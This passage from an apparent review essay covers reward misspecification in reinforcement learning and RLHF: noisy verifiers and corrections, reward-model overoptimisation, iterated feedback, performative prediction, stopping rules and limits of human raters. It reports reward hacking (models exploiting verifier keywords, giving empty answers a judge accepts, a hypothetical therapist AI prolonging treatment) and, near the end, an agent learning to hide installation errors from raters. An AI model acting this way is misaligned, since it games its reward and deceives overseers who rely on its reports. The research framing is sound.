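The direction of change matches the prediction in each regime. The experiment reveals little about the final result, though, because it stopped while the noisy runs were still behind, as Rad and colleagues acknowledge. The collapse at *J* = −0.1 looks surprisingly severe for a verifier only slightly worse than chance. Rad and colleagues suggest the failing model may have started writing answers that exceeded the system's length limit. These automatically scored zero, which would have added false negatives and lowered *J* further.

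The two runs with a *J* of 0.3 also differ, with the better result coming from the run with false negatives. Rad and colleagues say this supports their theory about the late stage of training, but that theory implies the opposite, since errors should eventually fall faster without false negatives. Their equation explains the result better. At 13% accuracy, scores from the verifier with false positives vary much more, so dividing by the standard deviation leaves a weaker signal. The run with false negatives should therefore learn more than twice as fast at first.

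"Rate, not fate" also has exceptions. Rad and colleagues find that if developers penalise movement away from the original model, training settles at an intermediate accuracy that depends on *J*, so random mistakes also affect the final result. Models also differ in how much noise they tolerate. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, when 40% of the questions had their rewards flipped, Qwen2.5-7B still rose from about 5% to 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped, even though *J* was still positive, at 0.4.

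In one study, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on the same test when trained with random rewards, compared with 29.1 when trained with correct ones. Random rewards have a *J* of 0, so the theory predicts no gain. Other model families gained little or got worse. Gupta and Joshi list several competing explanations, including that the model had already seen the test questions. For now, a gain on an old test with one model family is weak evidence that the training signal was any good.

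### What an average error rate hides

A developer who estimates one *J* for a whole set of tasks can miss tasks where training does harm. Suppose *J* is 0.8 on 90 tasks and −0.2 on the other 10. The average is

$$\frac{90 \times 0.8 + 10 \times (-0.2)}{100} = 0.7,$$

which looks excellent, but the equation applies to each task separately, so the model gets worse at the ten. More training makes this worse. (In practice, what the model learns on the 90 tasks may carry over to the ten and offset some of the harm.)

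A wrong answer key can easily make a task's *J* negative. The verifier then rejects every right answer, so FN is 1 and *J* is minus the false-positive rate. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a well-known set of programming problems, were wrong.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) notes that earlier theory averages over tasks. It instead measures where each task's tests wrongly accept code, before training starts. This kind of check seems to take little effort for what it offers. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of leaky programming tests in which examining 16 answers per task was enough to predict where the tests would reward wrong code, and repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the problem. But the leaks raised the score during training without affecting accuracy on new problems, so a fault that inflates the metric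 doesn't always damage the result.

### Correcting for known error rates

If developers know how often a verifier is wrong, they can correct for the errors. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose two such corrections in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. Both require the two error rates to add up to less than 1, so that *J* is positive.

The "backward" correction replaces each score *R* with

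$$\hat{R} = \frac{R - \text{FP}}{1 - \text{FP} - \text{FN}}.$$

If a verifier accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 30% of right ones, the corrected score is 1.6 for an accepted answer and −0.4 for a rejected one. A right answer then averages 0.7 × 1.6 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 1, and a wrong one averages 0.2 × 1.6 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0, just as with a perfect verifier. But the formula divides by *J*, so if *J* is only 0.1, the corrected scores are 10 points apart and training becomes very noisy.

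The "forward" correction needs only the false-negative rate (FN). It gives accepted answers a weight of FN and rejected ones FN − 1, here 0.3 and −0.7. On average, right answers get a weight of 0 and wrong ones get −0.5, so training moves in the right direction by making wrong answers less likely.

Cai and colleagues estimate the false-negative rate during training through appeals. They have a small AI verifier recheck a random sample of the answers that a rule-based checker rejects, and count how many it accepts. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

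| Model | Before training | Rule-based checker | AI judge | Checker with appeals | Appeals with forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The correction improves on the plain rule-based checker by 1.4 to 2.4 points, a modest but consistent gain across the four models. An AI judge alone did worse than the rule-based checker every time, and it left the Llama model less accurate than before training.

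The correction depends on how accurate the estimated false-negative rate is. If the AI verifier wrongly accepts some appeals, that estimate will be too high, and more appeals won't fix it. Cai and colleagues tested the effect of such errors by deliberately supplying wrong rates. The backward correction performed worse when the rates were too high, while the forward correction's performance hardly changed.

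Another experiment used mistakes that depend on the format of the answer. The verifier accepted 20% of wrong answers in every format, but it rejected 5% of right answers in some formats and 45% in others. *J* was therefore 0.75 or 0.35, which should have been enough for learning. Accuracy nevertheless fell from 20.3% to 17.6% without correction, but rose to 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward correction. A positive *J* may therefore not be enough for training to improve accuracy when mistakes depend on the answer, although a correction designed for random mistakes can still help.

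Gupta and Joshi, however, report a study in which the answer key contained wrong answers that the model itself tended to give. Forward correction failed there even with the true error rates, and only rechecking the answers in the key worked.

### Mistakes that a model can learn to cause

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested how a verifier's systematic mistakes affect training. They trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which the right answer can always be calculated, and added particular faults to a perfect verifier. With no faults, the models' accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%.

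Random mistakes by the verifier delayed training but had little effect on the final result, as Rad and colleagues predict. Systematic false negatives, even extreme ones, had the same effect. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic.

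Systematic false positives were much worse. One verifier accepted any answer close enough to the right one, and accuracy stopped improving well short of the normal level. After about 50 steps, almost every answer earned the reward, so getting closer earned little more. Another verifier accepted any answer that contained a chosen word. Gupta and Joshi report that the larger model stopped improving at 64.3% accuracy when the word was "Certainly" and ended at 0.6% when it was "python", compared with 85.6% with a perfect verifier.

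The two words had such different effects because they came with different behaviour. A model can start its answer with "Certainly" and still do the sum properly, but a model that uses the word "python" tends to write code for the sum and then make up the output. To measure this, Egashira and colleagues calculate whether, before training, answers containing a phrase are better or worse than average. Rewarding a common phrase that goes with worse answers tends to cause collapse, while rewarding one that goes with better answers tends to stop progress early. Rare phrases that go with worse answers usually disappear by themselves.

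So *J* at the start of training can't predict the outcome. The clearest evidence comes from a verifier that accepted approximate answers only if they were too high, or only if they were too low. At first it accepted fewer wrong answers than a verifier that allowed errors in both directions, so its *J* was higher, but it led to worse results. Allowing errors on one side seems to have pushed the model steadily in that direction. Systematic mistakes, unlike random ones, can become more common as the model trains.

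Occasional correct feedback helped in some cases. When Egashira and colleagues used a perfect verifier on one step in ten, the models that had stopped improving nearly recovered, though more slowly. The collapsing model still collapsed until they used it on every second step. Even then, the models usually kept producing the phrase that fooled the faulty verifier, but they also learned to do the sums properly. This is fairly encouraging for someone refining a metric with mild faults, because a little unbiased feedback made up for a lot of biased feedback. But good results don't show that the fault has gone, since the models could do the sums and still produce the phrase.

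Egashira and colleagues put these faults in by hand, on a simple task. Similar collapses happen with faults that nobody planted. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, 5 of 10 training runs against an AI judge collapsed, mostly because the model learned to give empty answers, which the judge accepted. Across the studies they survey, whether a model can learn to trigger a mistake matters more than how common the mistake is. They add that the theory for random mistakes does not yet have a counterpart for mistakes a model can learn to trigger. They also note that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

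### What a small leftover error can cost

If bias leaves only a small error in the metric, the results may be almost as good as possible or as bad as possible. In an example of the worst case from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, an agent stays at an intermediate goal and never goes on to the final one. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 100 for reaching the final goal and −1 for each step at the intermediate goal, and after reaching the final goal it has a 1% chance per step of getting to try again. It averages about 0.97 per step if it always goes on to the final goal, but −1, the lowest possible average, if it stays at the intermediate goal forever.

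The true reward at the intermediate goal is −1. If the metric gives it 0.9 instead, an error of 1.9, the agent still behaves perfectly. If the metric gives it 1.1, an error of 2.1, the agent gets a higher score by staying there and achieves the worst possible result. Both errors are tiny next to the final goal's reward of 100.

This makes refinement look useless until it suddenly works. A designer who starts with an error of 16 and halves it each round gets the worst possible result at 16, 8, 4 and 2, but the agent behaves perfectly when the error reaches 1. Someone who judged the revisions by their results would probably give up before then. If a bias kept the error from falling below 2, the results would never improve.

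The paper also shows how human feedback can produce a bias like this. When people compare two short pieces of behaviour, they consider both what each has achieved so far and where it is heading. A common way of training reward models assumes that people consider only what each has achieved so far. The paper proves that, with unlimited comparisons of single moves, a reward model trained this way ends up rewarding each situation for the future success that people expect from it. The learner's hypotheses again exclude the truth, and in the three-state example the reward model also leads to the worst possible result.

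Something similar has happened in practice. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. An agent trained on a learned reward stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely because the reward model rewarded it for being about to succeed. The paper notes that this was only a game and that its formal definition of the error is probably too strict for real settings, and its theorem about slight errors covers only the three-state example.

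The paper's most realistic case is a hypothetical AI therapist for patients who compulsively wash their hands. One step in the treatment is to get a patient to wait a minute before washing. If the metric rewards that step, and a cured patient no longer needs the therapist, the system scores highest by repeating the step and never finishing the treatment. According to the paper, a well-meaning provider would notice and fix this, but the system might then repeat another step that needs its own fix. The provider would soon finish making these fixes if the treatment had only a few such steps, but with thousands, the process could take longer than any patient would wait.

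## Whether correction keeps up with optimisation

Even if the feedback contains no bias, correction can fall behind, because optimising for a revised metric creates new errors while people are still fixing the old ones. A small made-up model illustrates this. Each round of correction removes half of the remaining error *e*, and the optimisation that follows adds 1 new unit:

$$e_{n+1} = \tfrac{1}{2}e_n + 1.$$

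Starting from 8, the error falls to 5, 3.5 and 2.75, and it settles at 2, where each round removes as much error as it adds. A metric that started out perfect would end up at the same level, with its error rising from 0 to 1, 1.5 and 1.75. The quality of the initial metric therefore has no lasting effect in this model.

If each round of optimisation adds the same amount of error, the total settles at that amount divided by the share people remove each round. If they removed 80%, it would settle at 1.25 times the amount added per round. The total goes to zero only if the new error does too, for example by halving each round. The earlier estimate that ten rounds of halving leave one fault in a thousand holds only if no round adds new faults. If the new error grew by 10% a round because the optimiser kept getting stronger, the total would eventually grow by 10% a round too.

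Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee requires updates to arrive before the optimiser has moved too far. It doesn't include an estimate of how quickly real optimisation creates errors, so we need experiments to measure that.

### How the true score rises and falls

The usual starting point is a 2022 experiment in which Gao and colleagues replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to score 100,000 pairs of answers and labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the preferred one. They then trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons, optimised a language model against each reward model, and tracked the gold model's scores for its answers.

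They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained model and the original, which is roughly how different their answers have become. Writing *d* for the square root of this divergence, they found that under reinforcement learning the gold score approximately follows

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here α reflects how much the true score gains from optimisation, and β reflects how quickly overoptimisation eats into the gain. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the formula gives these scores:

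| Distance *d* | Gold score |
|---|---|
| 5 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 4.2 |
| 20 | 5.0 |
| 40 | 3.1 |
| 60 | −1.4 |

The score peaks at a distance of about 20, and by 60 the model is worse than before training. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so developers could optimise against them for longer. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

Gao and colleagues then used the formula to estimate what would happen if developers collected new feedback and trained a new reward model several times along the way. If *k* rounds each cover a distance of *d*/*k*, the total score is

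$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\right) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k).$$

Splitting the same amount of optimisation into *k* rounds therefore adds βd log *k* to the score. In the example, one round of 20 scores about 5.0, while four rounds of 5 score about 12.

This is a large gain, but it assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, and that distances add up, so that four rounds of 5 take the model as far as one round of 20. Gao and colleagues did not test either assumption. They also warn that the result can only hold up to some number of rounds. With a hundred rounds of 0.2, for example, the formula gives a score of about 28, although a model with no overoptimisation (β = 0) would score only 20. The logarithm of a number below 1 is negative, which turns the penalty for overoptimisation into a bonus.

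Extra rounds also leave the α term unchanged. Gao and colleagues link this term to the regressional form of Goodhart's law, in which optimisation selects for noise as well as quality. If noise in the reward model lowered α from 1.2 to 1, it would cost 4 points over a distance of 20, whether developers covered it in one round or four. (Pooling the feedback from several rounds might reduce the noise, but the formula holds α fixed.)

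### How much optimisation the feedback supports

Gao and colleagues found that more feedback reduces overoptimisation, but they could not find a clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theory and experiments, the achievable gain in true reward is roughly proportional to

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}},$$

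where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence that developers allow.

*M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different answers. If the true quality of answers is normally distributed, even the best of 2*M* answers is expected to be at most about √(2 log 2*M*) standard deviations above the average. Someone who knows nothing about the answers that weren't compared can't do better than choosing that one. This is why optimising much beyond *K* = log *M* gains nothing more from the feedback and risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

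Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. Their formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. Noise in the comparisons didn't change the shape of the relationship, which fits the earlier finding that random mistakes mostly slow learning down.

Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log *M*, which raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. Doubling the gain achievable with a thousand comparisons would take a trillion.

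However, the theory assumes that people choose which answers to compare without any information about how good they are. Repeated refinement breaks this assumption, because in each round people compare answers from a model that earlier feedback has improved. Collecting feedback in rounds may therefore achieve more than the formula suggests for the same number of comparisons.

### Four rounds in practice

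Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the repeated procedure whose effects Gao and colleagues had only calculated. In each round, a language model with 410 million parameters wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and a gold model with 7 billion parameters picked the better one. They trained a new reward model on these choices, with 70 million parameters in most runs and 160 million in others, and then trained the language model against it for 6,000 steps. They ran four rounds and repeated each variant with eight random seeds, except for one variant where they had the resources for only four.

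The most successful variant trained each reward model on all the comparisons collected so far and restarted the language model from its original state every round. The gap between the learned score and the gold score narrowed from round to round, and the gold score rose. In most variants the gains had levelled off after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained in every variant after the fourth. Wolf and colleagues also found that the average scores understated the remaining problem. In every round, the full distributions of learned and gold scores moved apart again late in training.

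Even so, the improvement was substantial. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. In the fourth, it stayed positive beyond that point with every method of combining the comparisons, as long as the language model restarted from its original state. Pooling all the comparisons worked best, partly because the last reward model was then trained on about four times as many. But reward models trained only on the latest 1,000 comparisons also did much better than the first-round model, so it seems to help that the comparisons cover answers like those the optimised model produces.

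Wolf and colleagues also tried carrying the language model over from one round to the next, which was the worst option. The model overoptimised in the first two rounds and never recovered, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. By then its answers had become less varied, so training had less to select from. Starting partway between the old and new models led to steady improvement on average, but the worst runs still did not recover.

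This appears to conflict with the *k*-round formula, which assumes that each round continues from where the last one ended. The two results are compatible if the outcome depends on the length of the rounds. With the same made-up α and β, a round of distance 60 scores −1.4, and four such rounds score −5.7. More rounds help only when each one stops before it does harm, and the rounds in this experiment were long enough to overoptimise.

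Restarting also requires the damage to be reversible, as it is when a developer can reload an old copy of the model.

The raters were perfect by design, as in the experiment by Gao and colleagues, so the results don't account for any gap between what raters choose and what people want.

### New exploits after retraining

In a more recent experiment using human preferences, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*) trained one model to write a counsellor's replies to patients and another to write short stories. The counselling reward model had learned from the preferences of clinical psychologists. The researchers checked progress with two outside benchmarks, MindEval for mental health conversations and another for creative writing.

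Both reward scores kept rising through 200 training steps, but both benchmark scores peaked and then fell. The counselling model began about 60% of its replies with "Okay", up from almost none. Nearly all the stories contained the word "galactic", regardless of the prompt.

Baldo and colleagues then tried to repair the counselling reward model. Using a list of behaviours it wrongly favoured, they built about 15,000 new pairs, each containing a good reply with none of these behaviours and another reply with at least one. They added these pairs to the original 30,000 or so examples, retrained the reward model and trained a new counsellor against it. The benchmark score again rose and then fell. The new counsellor's exploits were mostly different from the earlier ones, similar to the new unit of error in the halving model.

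The usual check on a reward model, its accuracy on a fixed set of test comparisons, would not have revealed this, because the old reward model scored 78.48% and the new one 78.61%. *EvoRS* (2026) notes more generally that accuracy on a fixed set doesn't ensure that a reward stays informative as the model under training changes.

I would be wrong to read this as a full test of fresh human feedback, though.

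No psychologist judged the new pairs. The researchers chose the preferred replies partly because the old reward model had scored them highly, so any error missing from their list could remain after the repair.

Their own method corrects the reward during training. Every five steps, a second language model reads 32 recent replies with their reward scores and writes at most one new penalty for a bad habit that the reward model seems to favour. A third model then checks every reply and deducts half a point for each penalty that applies.

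| Task | Reward | Best benchmark score | Final benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling | With penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Stories | Reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Stories | With penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Faster correction raised the peak score and slowed the decline in both tasks. Final scores were still below the peaks, although some of that gap may be due to chance, since the highest of many noisy scores tends to overstate performance. Correction also still came late. Replies that began with "Okay" spread just as before until a penalty for them took effect, and Baldo and colleagues acknowledge that their method can only catch behaviour that has already appeared.

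### Reward models that learn during training

Other researchers update the reward model while the language model trains. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes a general shift towards this joint training. Joint training should reduce the mismatch between old feedback and new answers, but how much it can correct depends on where the new information comes from.

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, update a small part of the reward model after every training step without new human judgements. The reward model receives the language model's internal activations, which they found to be related to human preferences. For each prompt, they train the reward model to prefer the answer it scored highest to the one it scored lowest. The method raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of conversational answers, by 5.2% to 8.0%. This gain suggests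 that the activations contain useful information. But if the reward model overrates an answer, the update trains it to keep doing so.

An outside check can prevent some of that. In *Evidence-Augmented Policy Optimization with Reward Co-Evolution for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026), a reward model scores the evidence that a language model extracts from long documents. The reward model also learns during training, but only from examples that pass a filter based on whether the final answer was correct. This seems a better basis for correction, though it works only when someone can check the answer. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that adaptation alone is not enough if the model and its evaluator settle into a new, less visible form of reward hacking.

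Accurate feedback may not be enough either. Ordinary training optimises the language model against the current reward model as if the reward were fixed, even though the language model's answers will become training data for the next reward model. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* shows mathematically that accounting for this effect would steer the language model away from answers that the reward model currently overrates. Ordinary training instead steers it towards those answers, and the next reward model learns mostly from them. In the paper's small simulations, collapse was still likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true values, even though the feedback reported them accurately.

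A reward model that is too simple can cause overcorrection even when every judgement it learns from is correct. For example, a reward model that can only add or subtract a fixed amount per word cannot represent an ideal length. If the answers it sees are much too long, it learns that shorter is better. The language model then makes its answers much too short, and the next reward model learns that longer is better.

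The paper's remedy is a training penalty that accounts for the language model's effect on the next reward model. Adding it produced better answers than ordinary repeated RLHF in a test with Llama-3.2-1B, but that is a very small model by current standards.

### When a metric changes what it measures

Using a metric can also change what it is supposed to measure. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that considers a loan applicant risky and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes the applicant more likely to default. The bank can retrain its model on the latest repayments, but the new model will change interest rates, and therefore repayments, again.

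Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two possible end points of this process, a stable model and an optimal one. A model is stable if retraining it on the data its use produces gives the same model. A stable model need not be optimal, because optimality requires that no other model would predict better when each is tested on the data its own use produces.

They illustrate the difference with a coin whose chance of landing heads depends on the forecast. The same arithmetic applies to a made-up website that predicts what share of viewers will like a film. If it predicts 50%, then 70% like the film, and every 10 points it adds to the prediction persuade another 2% of viewers. Let *x* be the amount by which the prediction exceeds 50%, as a fraction. If the website always predicts the last result, then

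$$x_{t+1} = 0.2 + 0.2x_t.$$

The predictions go from 50% to 70%, 74% and 74.8%, converging to 75%. When the website predicts 75%, exactly 75% of viewers like the film, so the website has no reason to change its prediction.

But 75% doesn't minimise the prediction error. The average squared error for individual viewers is 0.1875 at this stable point, and it would fall to about 0.1833 if the website predicted 83.3%. That prediction would be too high, since only 76.7% of viewers would then like the film, but viewers would be easier to predict because they would agree with one another slightly more. Retraining can't reach this point because it treats the latest audience as fixed.

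The optimum here is best only by the metric, prediction error. A film website that cares about honest advice should prefer the stable point. The difference could be serious for the bank, which might make its customers more predictable by charging rates that almost guarantee default. A process that fails to reach the metric's optimum can therefore produce a better outcome.

Retraining converges to a single stable point under three conditions, which *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, sets out. The loss must have a curvature of at least some positive number γ, so that it clearly favours one model over its neighbours. The slope of the loss must change smoothly with the model and the data, at a rate of at most *L*. And the data must not react too strongly to the model. If changing the model by one unit shifts the data by at most ε, the requirement is

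$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{L}.$$

In the film example, γ and *L* are both 2, so ε has to be below 1. Here ε is 0.2, so each round reduces the distance to the stable point to a fifth of what it was. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, under similar conditions, the stable and optimal points lie close together, as they do in this example.

When a condition fails, retraining may never settle. Suppose a navigation app predicts which of two roads will be congested, and every driver believes it. If it predicts congestion on the first road, everyone takes the second. After retraining, the app predicts congestion on the second road, so everyone switches back. The predicted share of traffic on the first road alternates between 100% and 0% forever.

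Older data can help here. If the app instead predicts the average of all earlier results, its third prediction is 50%, half the drivers take each road, and the prediction stays there. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that retraining converges for a broader class of problems when it uses data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one. Wolf and colleagues also got their best results by keeping old data, though probably for a different reason, since their reward models mainly needed more examples.

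These theorems don't provide a guarantee for RLHF. Reward models are usually neural networks, whose loss doesn't have the required curvature, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how much a language model's answers change when the reward model changes. The theory is more useful as a warning that a metric can stop changing without becoming a good one.

### When to stop

If correction can't keep up, people can slow the optimisation down or end it early. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, a penalty for moving away from the original model affected the gold score in the same way as stopping early. Choosing when to stop is hard because the metric keeps rising after the true score has started to fall.

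*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) derives a stopping rule for agents in small simulated worlds. The paper represents an agent's behaviour as a point whose coordinates are how often the agent takes each action in each situation. A reward is a direction in the same space, so there is some angle between the metric and the true reward.

The possible behaviours form a solid with flat faces. An agent that starts inside it first moves straight along the metric's arrow, which also raises the true reward as long as the angle between that arrow and the true reward's arrow is less than 90°. When the agent reaches a face, it can go no further in that direction, so it slides along the face in a direction that still raises the metric but may lower the true reward.

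Suppose the designer knows that the two arrows are at most 30° apart. Moving in a direction up to 60° away from the metric's arrow can't lower the true reward, because even in the worst case the total angle is 90°. The designer can tell the direction from how fast the metric rises. At 60° it rises at half its maximum rate, since cos 60° = 0.5, so the designer should stop once the rate drops below half. In general, if the largest possible angle between the arrows is θ, the rule is to stop when

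$$\frac{\text{gain in the metric}}{\text{change in behaviour}} < \sin\theta \times \text{maximum rate}.$$

A designer with a perfect metric (θ = 0) can keep optimising until the metric stops rising, but one who can't rule out a 90° angle between the metric and the goal shouldn't start optimising.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on thousands of randomly generated combinations of worlds and rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases without the rule and in none with it, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world. The loss is this large because the rule guards against a fall in every true reward within the permitted angle, and most of those would have kept rising. The rule therefore makes sense mainly where a fall would be much worse than a missed gain.

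The guarantee also depends on knowing θ. A designer who believes the angle is at most 30° will accept directions up to 60° away from the metric's arrow. If the angle is really 50°, only directions up to 40° away are safe. Karwowski and colleagues acknowledge that if the assumed θ is too small, the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule at all. In large environments, calculating how often an agent takes each action in each situation also takes a lot of computation.

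Neth's suggestion to stop when things get worse requires people to notice the damage. This rule can stop the agent before any damage occurs, but it requires people to know how wrong the metric could be. They could also use it to decide when to refine the metric. They would optimise until the rule stops the agent, collect more feedback to narrow the range of possible true rewards, and then continue with a smaller θ. Karwowski and colleagues mostly leave this to future work, but it would tie the amount of optimisation to the amount of correction, unlike fixed rounds of 6,000 steps.

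One proposal is to estimate θ, the angle between the metric and the true reward, by comparing the metric with a more expensive evaluation, such as expert judgement. If the experts overrate the same behaviour as the metric does, the estimated angle will be too small and the agent will stop optimising too late.

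## Whether the people giving feedback can see what is wrong

Gao and colleagues used perfect raters in their experiment, which leaves out any gap between the labels people give and what they intend. The gap can have a mundane cause, such as raters choosing an answer that only appears to do what they wanted, or a philosophical one, since it may be unclear what a person's preferences are. Faster correction can't close this gap if the same raters make the corrections.

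### More rounds with the same raters

Suppose a model writes three kinds of answer. Raters approve 80% of its correct answers, 20% of its plainly wrong ones, and 90% of its convincing but wrong ones. Each round of training multiplies the share of each kind by its approval rate, then rescales the shares to total 100%. The reward model predicts the raters perfectly, so it adds no error.

| Round | Correct | Plainly wrong | Convincingly wrong | Approved by raters |
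|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 38% | 2% | 57% |
| 1 | 84% | 13% | 3% | 72% |
| 4 | 95% | 0% | 5% | 80% |
| 10 | 90% | 0% | 10% | 81% |
| 30 | 47% | 0% | 53% | 85% |
| 50 | 8% | 0% | 92% | 89% |

The first four rounds help a lot because they remove the mistakes that raters can see. After that, training has only the difference between 80% and 90% to work on, so the convincing mistakes spread. Approval rises throughout. Even with more judgements from the same raters, training would still end up producing the kind of answer they approve of most.

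At the start, the raters are over 50 percentage points more likely to approve a right answer than a wrong one, which would be more than enough if their mistakes were random. By round 50 they are 10 points less likely to approve a right answer than a wrong one, because nearly all the wrong answers are now of the kind that fools them. If they approved these convincing wrong answers only 70% of the time, further rounds would remove them too. So raters can make many mistakes without doing lasting harm, as long as they don't approve any kind of wrong answer more often than the right one.

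Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that much of the disagreement between raters is systematic, so a larger pool of raters would not average it away. People answer questions on which they have no opinion, make up a preference on the spot from the context, or read the same question differently. In two RLHF datasets, raters' inconsistency leaned in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. This doesn't show which verdicts were right, but labels that depend so heavily on who is in the pool are an unreliable basis for correcting a metric.

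### Telling preferences from mistakes

Perhaps a system could work out from people's behaviour which of their choices are mistakes, and then pursue what they really want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone doesn't contain enough information for this. They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which represents what the person wants, and a planner *p*, which turns wants into actions and includes all of the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour,

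$$\pi = p(R).$$

A rater who always picks the longer of two answers may want long answers and choose well. She may also want accurate answers and mistake length for accuracy, or want short answers and choose wrongly every time. All three explanations predict the same choices, so watching her for longer doesn't show which is true. More generally, for any behaviour and any reward function, there is some planner (a way of turning goals into actions) that would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

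Scientists usually deal with this sort of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and find that choosing the simplest favours the wrong descriptions. Adding only a few lines to a program that reproduces the rater's behaviour gives a description in which she wants to do exactly what she does, or one in which she wants nothing. Two minus signs, one on her wants and one on her planner, turn a reasonable description of her into its opposite.

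Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally that a reasonable description probably needs much more detail, and they call this a conjecture. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of the buyers' biases would have to specify by how much, and for which buyers. The measure of simplicity also depends on the programming language, so the result holds only for languages that can express these basic operations briefly.

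They call their result "no reason for despair". People often agree when they judge one another's wants and mistakes, so they must share some assumptions that they didn't get from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few such assumptions, together with enough data, would let a system infer the rest. For the rater above, it might be enough to assume that she judges better with an hour and the sources than with one minute and no sources. If she stops picking the longer answers when given the extra time and the sources, her earlier preference for length was probably a mistake.

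This reply seems good for questions of fact, such as whether a program runs, where developers often have other evidence. It is less reassuring for questions of value. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people assess even their own values differently depending on the order of the questions. Someone would have to decide which assessment counts as the considered one, and further observation would not settle that.

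### Seeing only part of what happened

Raters with clear preferences and sensible judgment can still reward the wrong thing when they can't see part of the system's work. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study raters who form a belief about what happened from what they can see, and prefer whatever seems better given that belief. With unlimited comparisons from these raters, ordinary RLHF trains the system to make its work look as good as possible to them.

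In one of their examples, an agent installs two pieces of software and the rater reads the log. If the second installation fails, the agent can let the error messages appear or suppress them. An empty log could mean that the agent never tried the second installation, or that it failed and hid the errors. Suppose a success is worth 6, a visible failure −5, a hidden failure −6 and not trying 0. Half of all attempts succeed, and a success always shows in the log. The rater thinks the two explanations for an empty log are equally likely, so the rater gives an empty log a score of −3, the average of 0 and −6.

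| What the agent does | True average value | Value as the rater sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows any errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs and hides any errors | 0 | 1.5 |
| Doesn't try | 0 | −3 |

The agent learns to hide its errors. To prevent this, the rater would have to believe that more than five out of six empty logs come from hidden failures.

But suspicion can also do damage. In another example from Lang and colleagues, a successful installation produces no message unless the agent turns on a long, detailed log, which the rater would rather not read. A rater who suspects that silent agents have done nothing will train the agent to produce the log every time. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and they call the hiding of errors deceptive inflation. They compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting showing his adviser what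 he did last week, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

They prove that a policy that looks best to the raters but isn't must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, when compared with a truly best policy that doesn't look best to them. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater.

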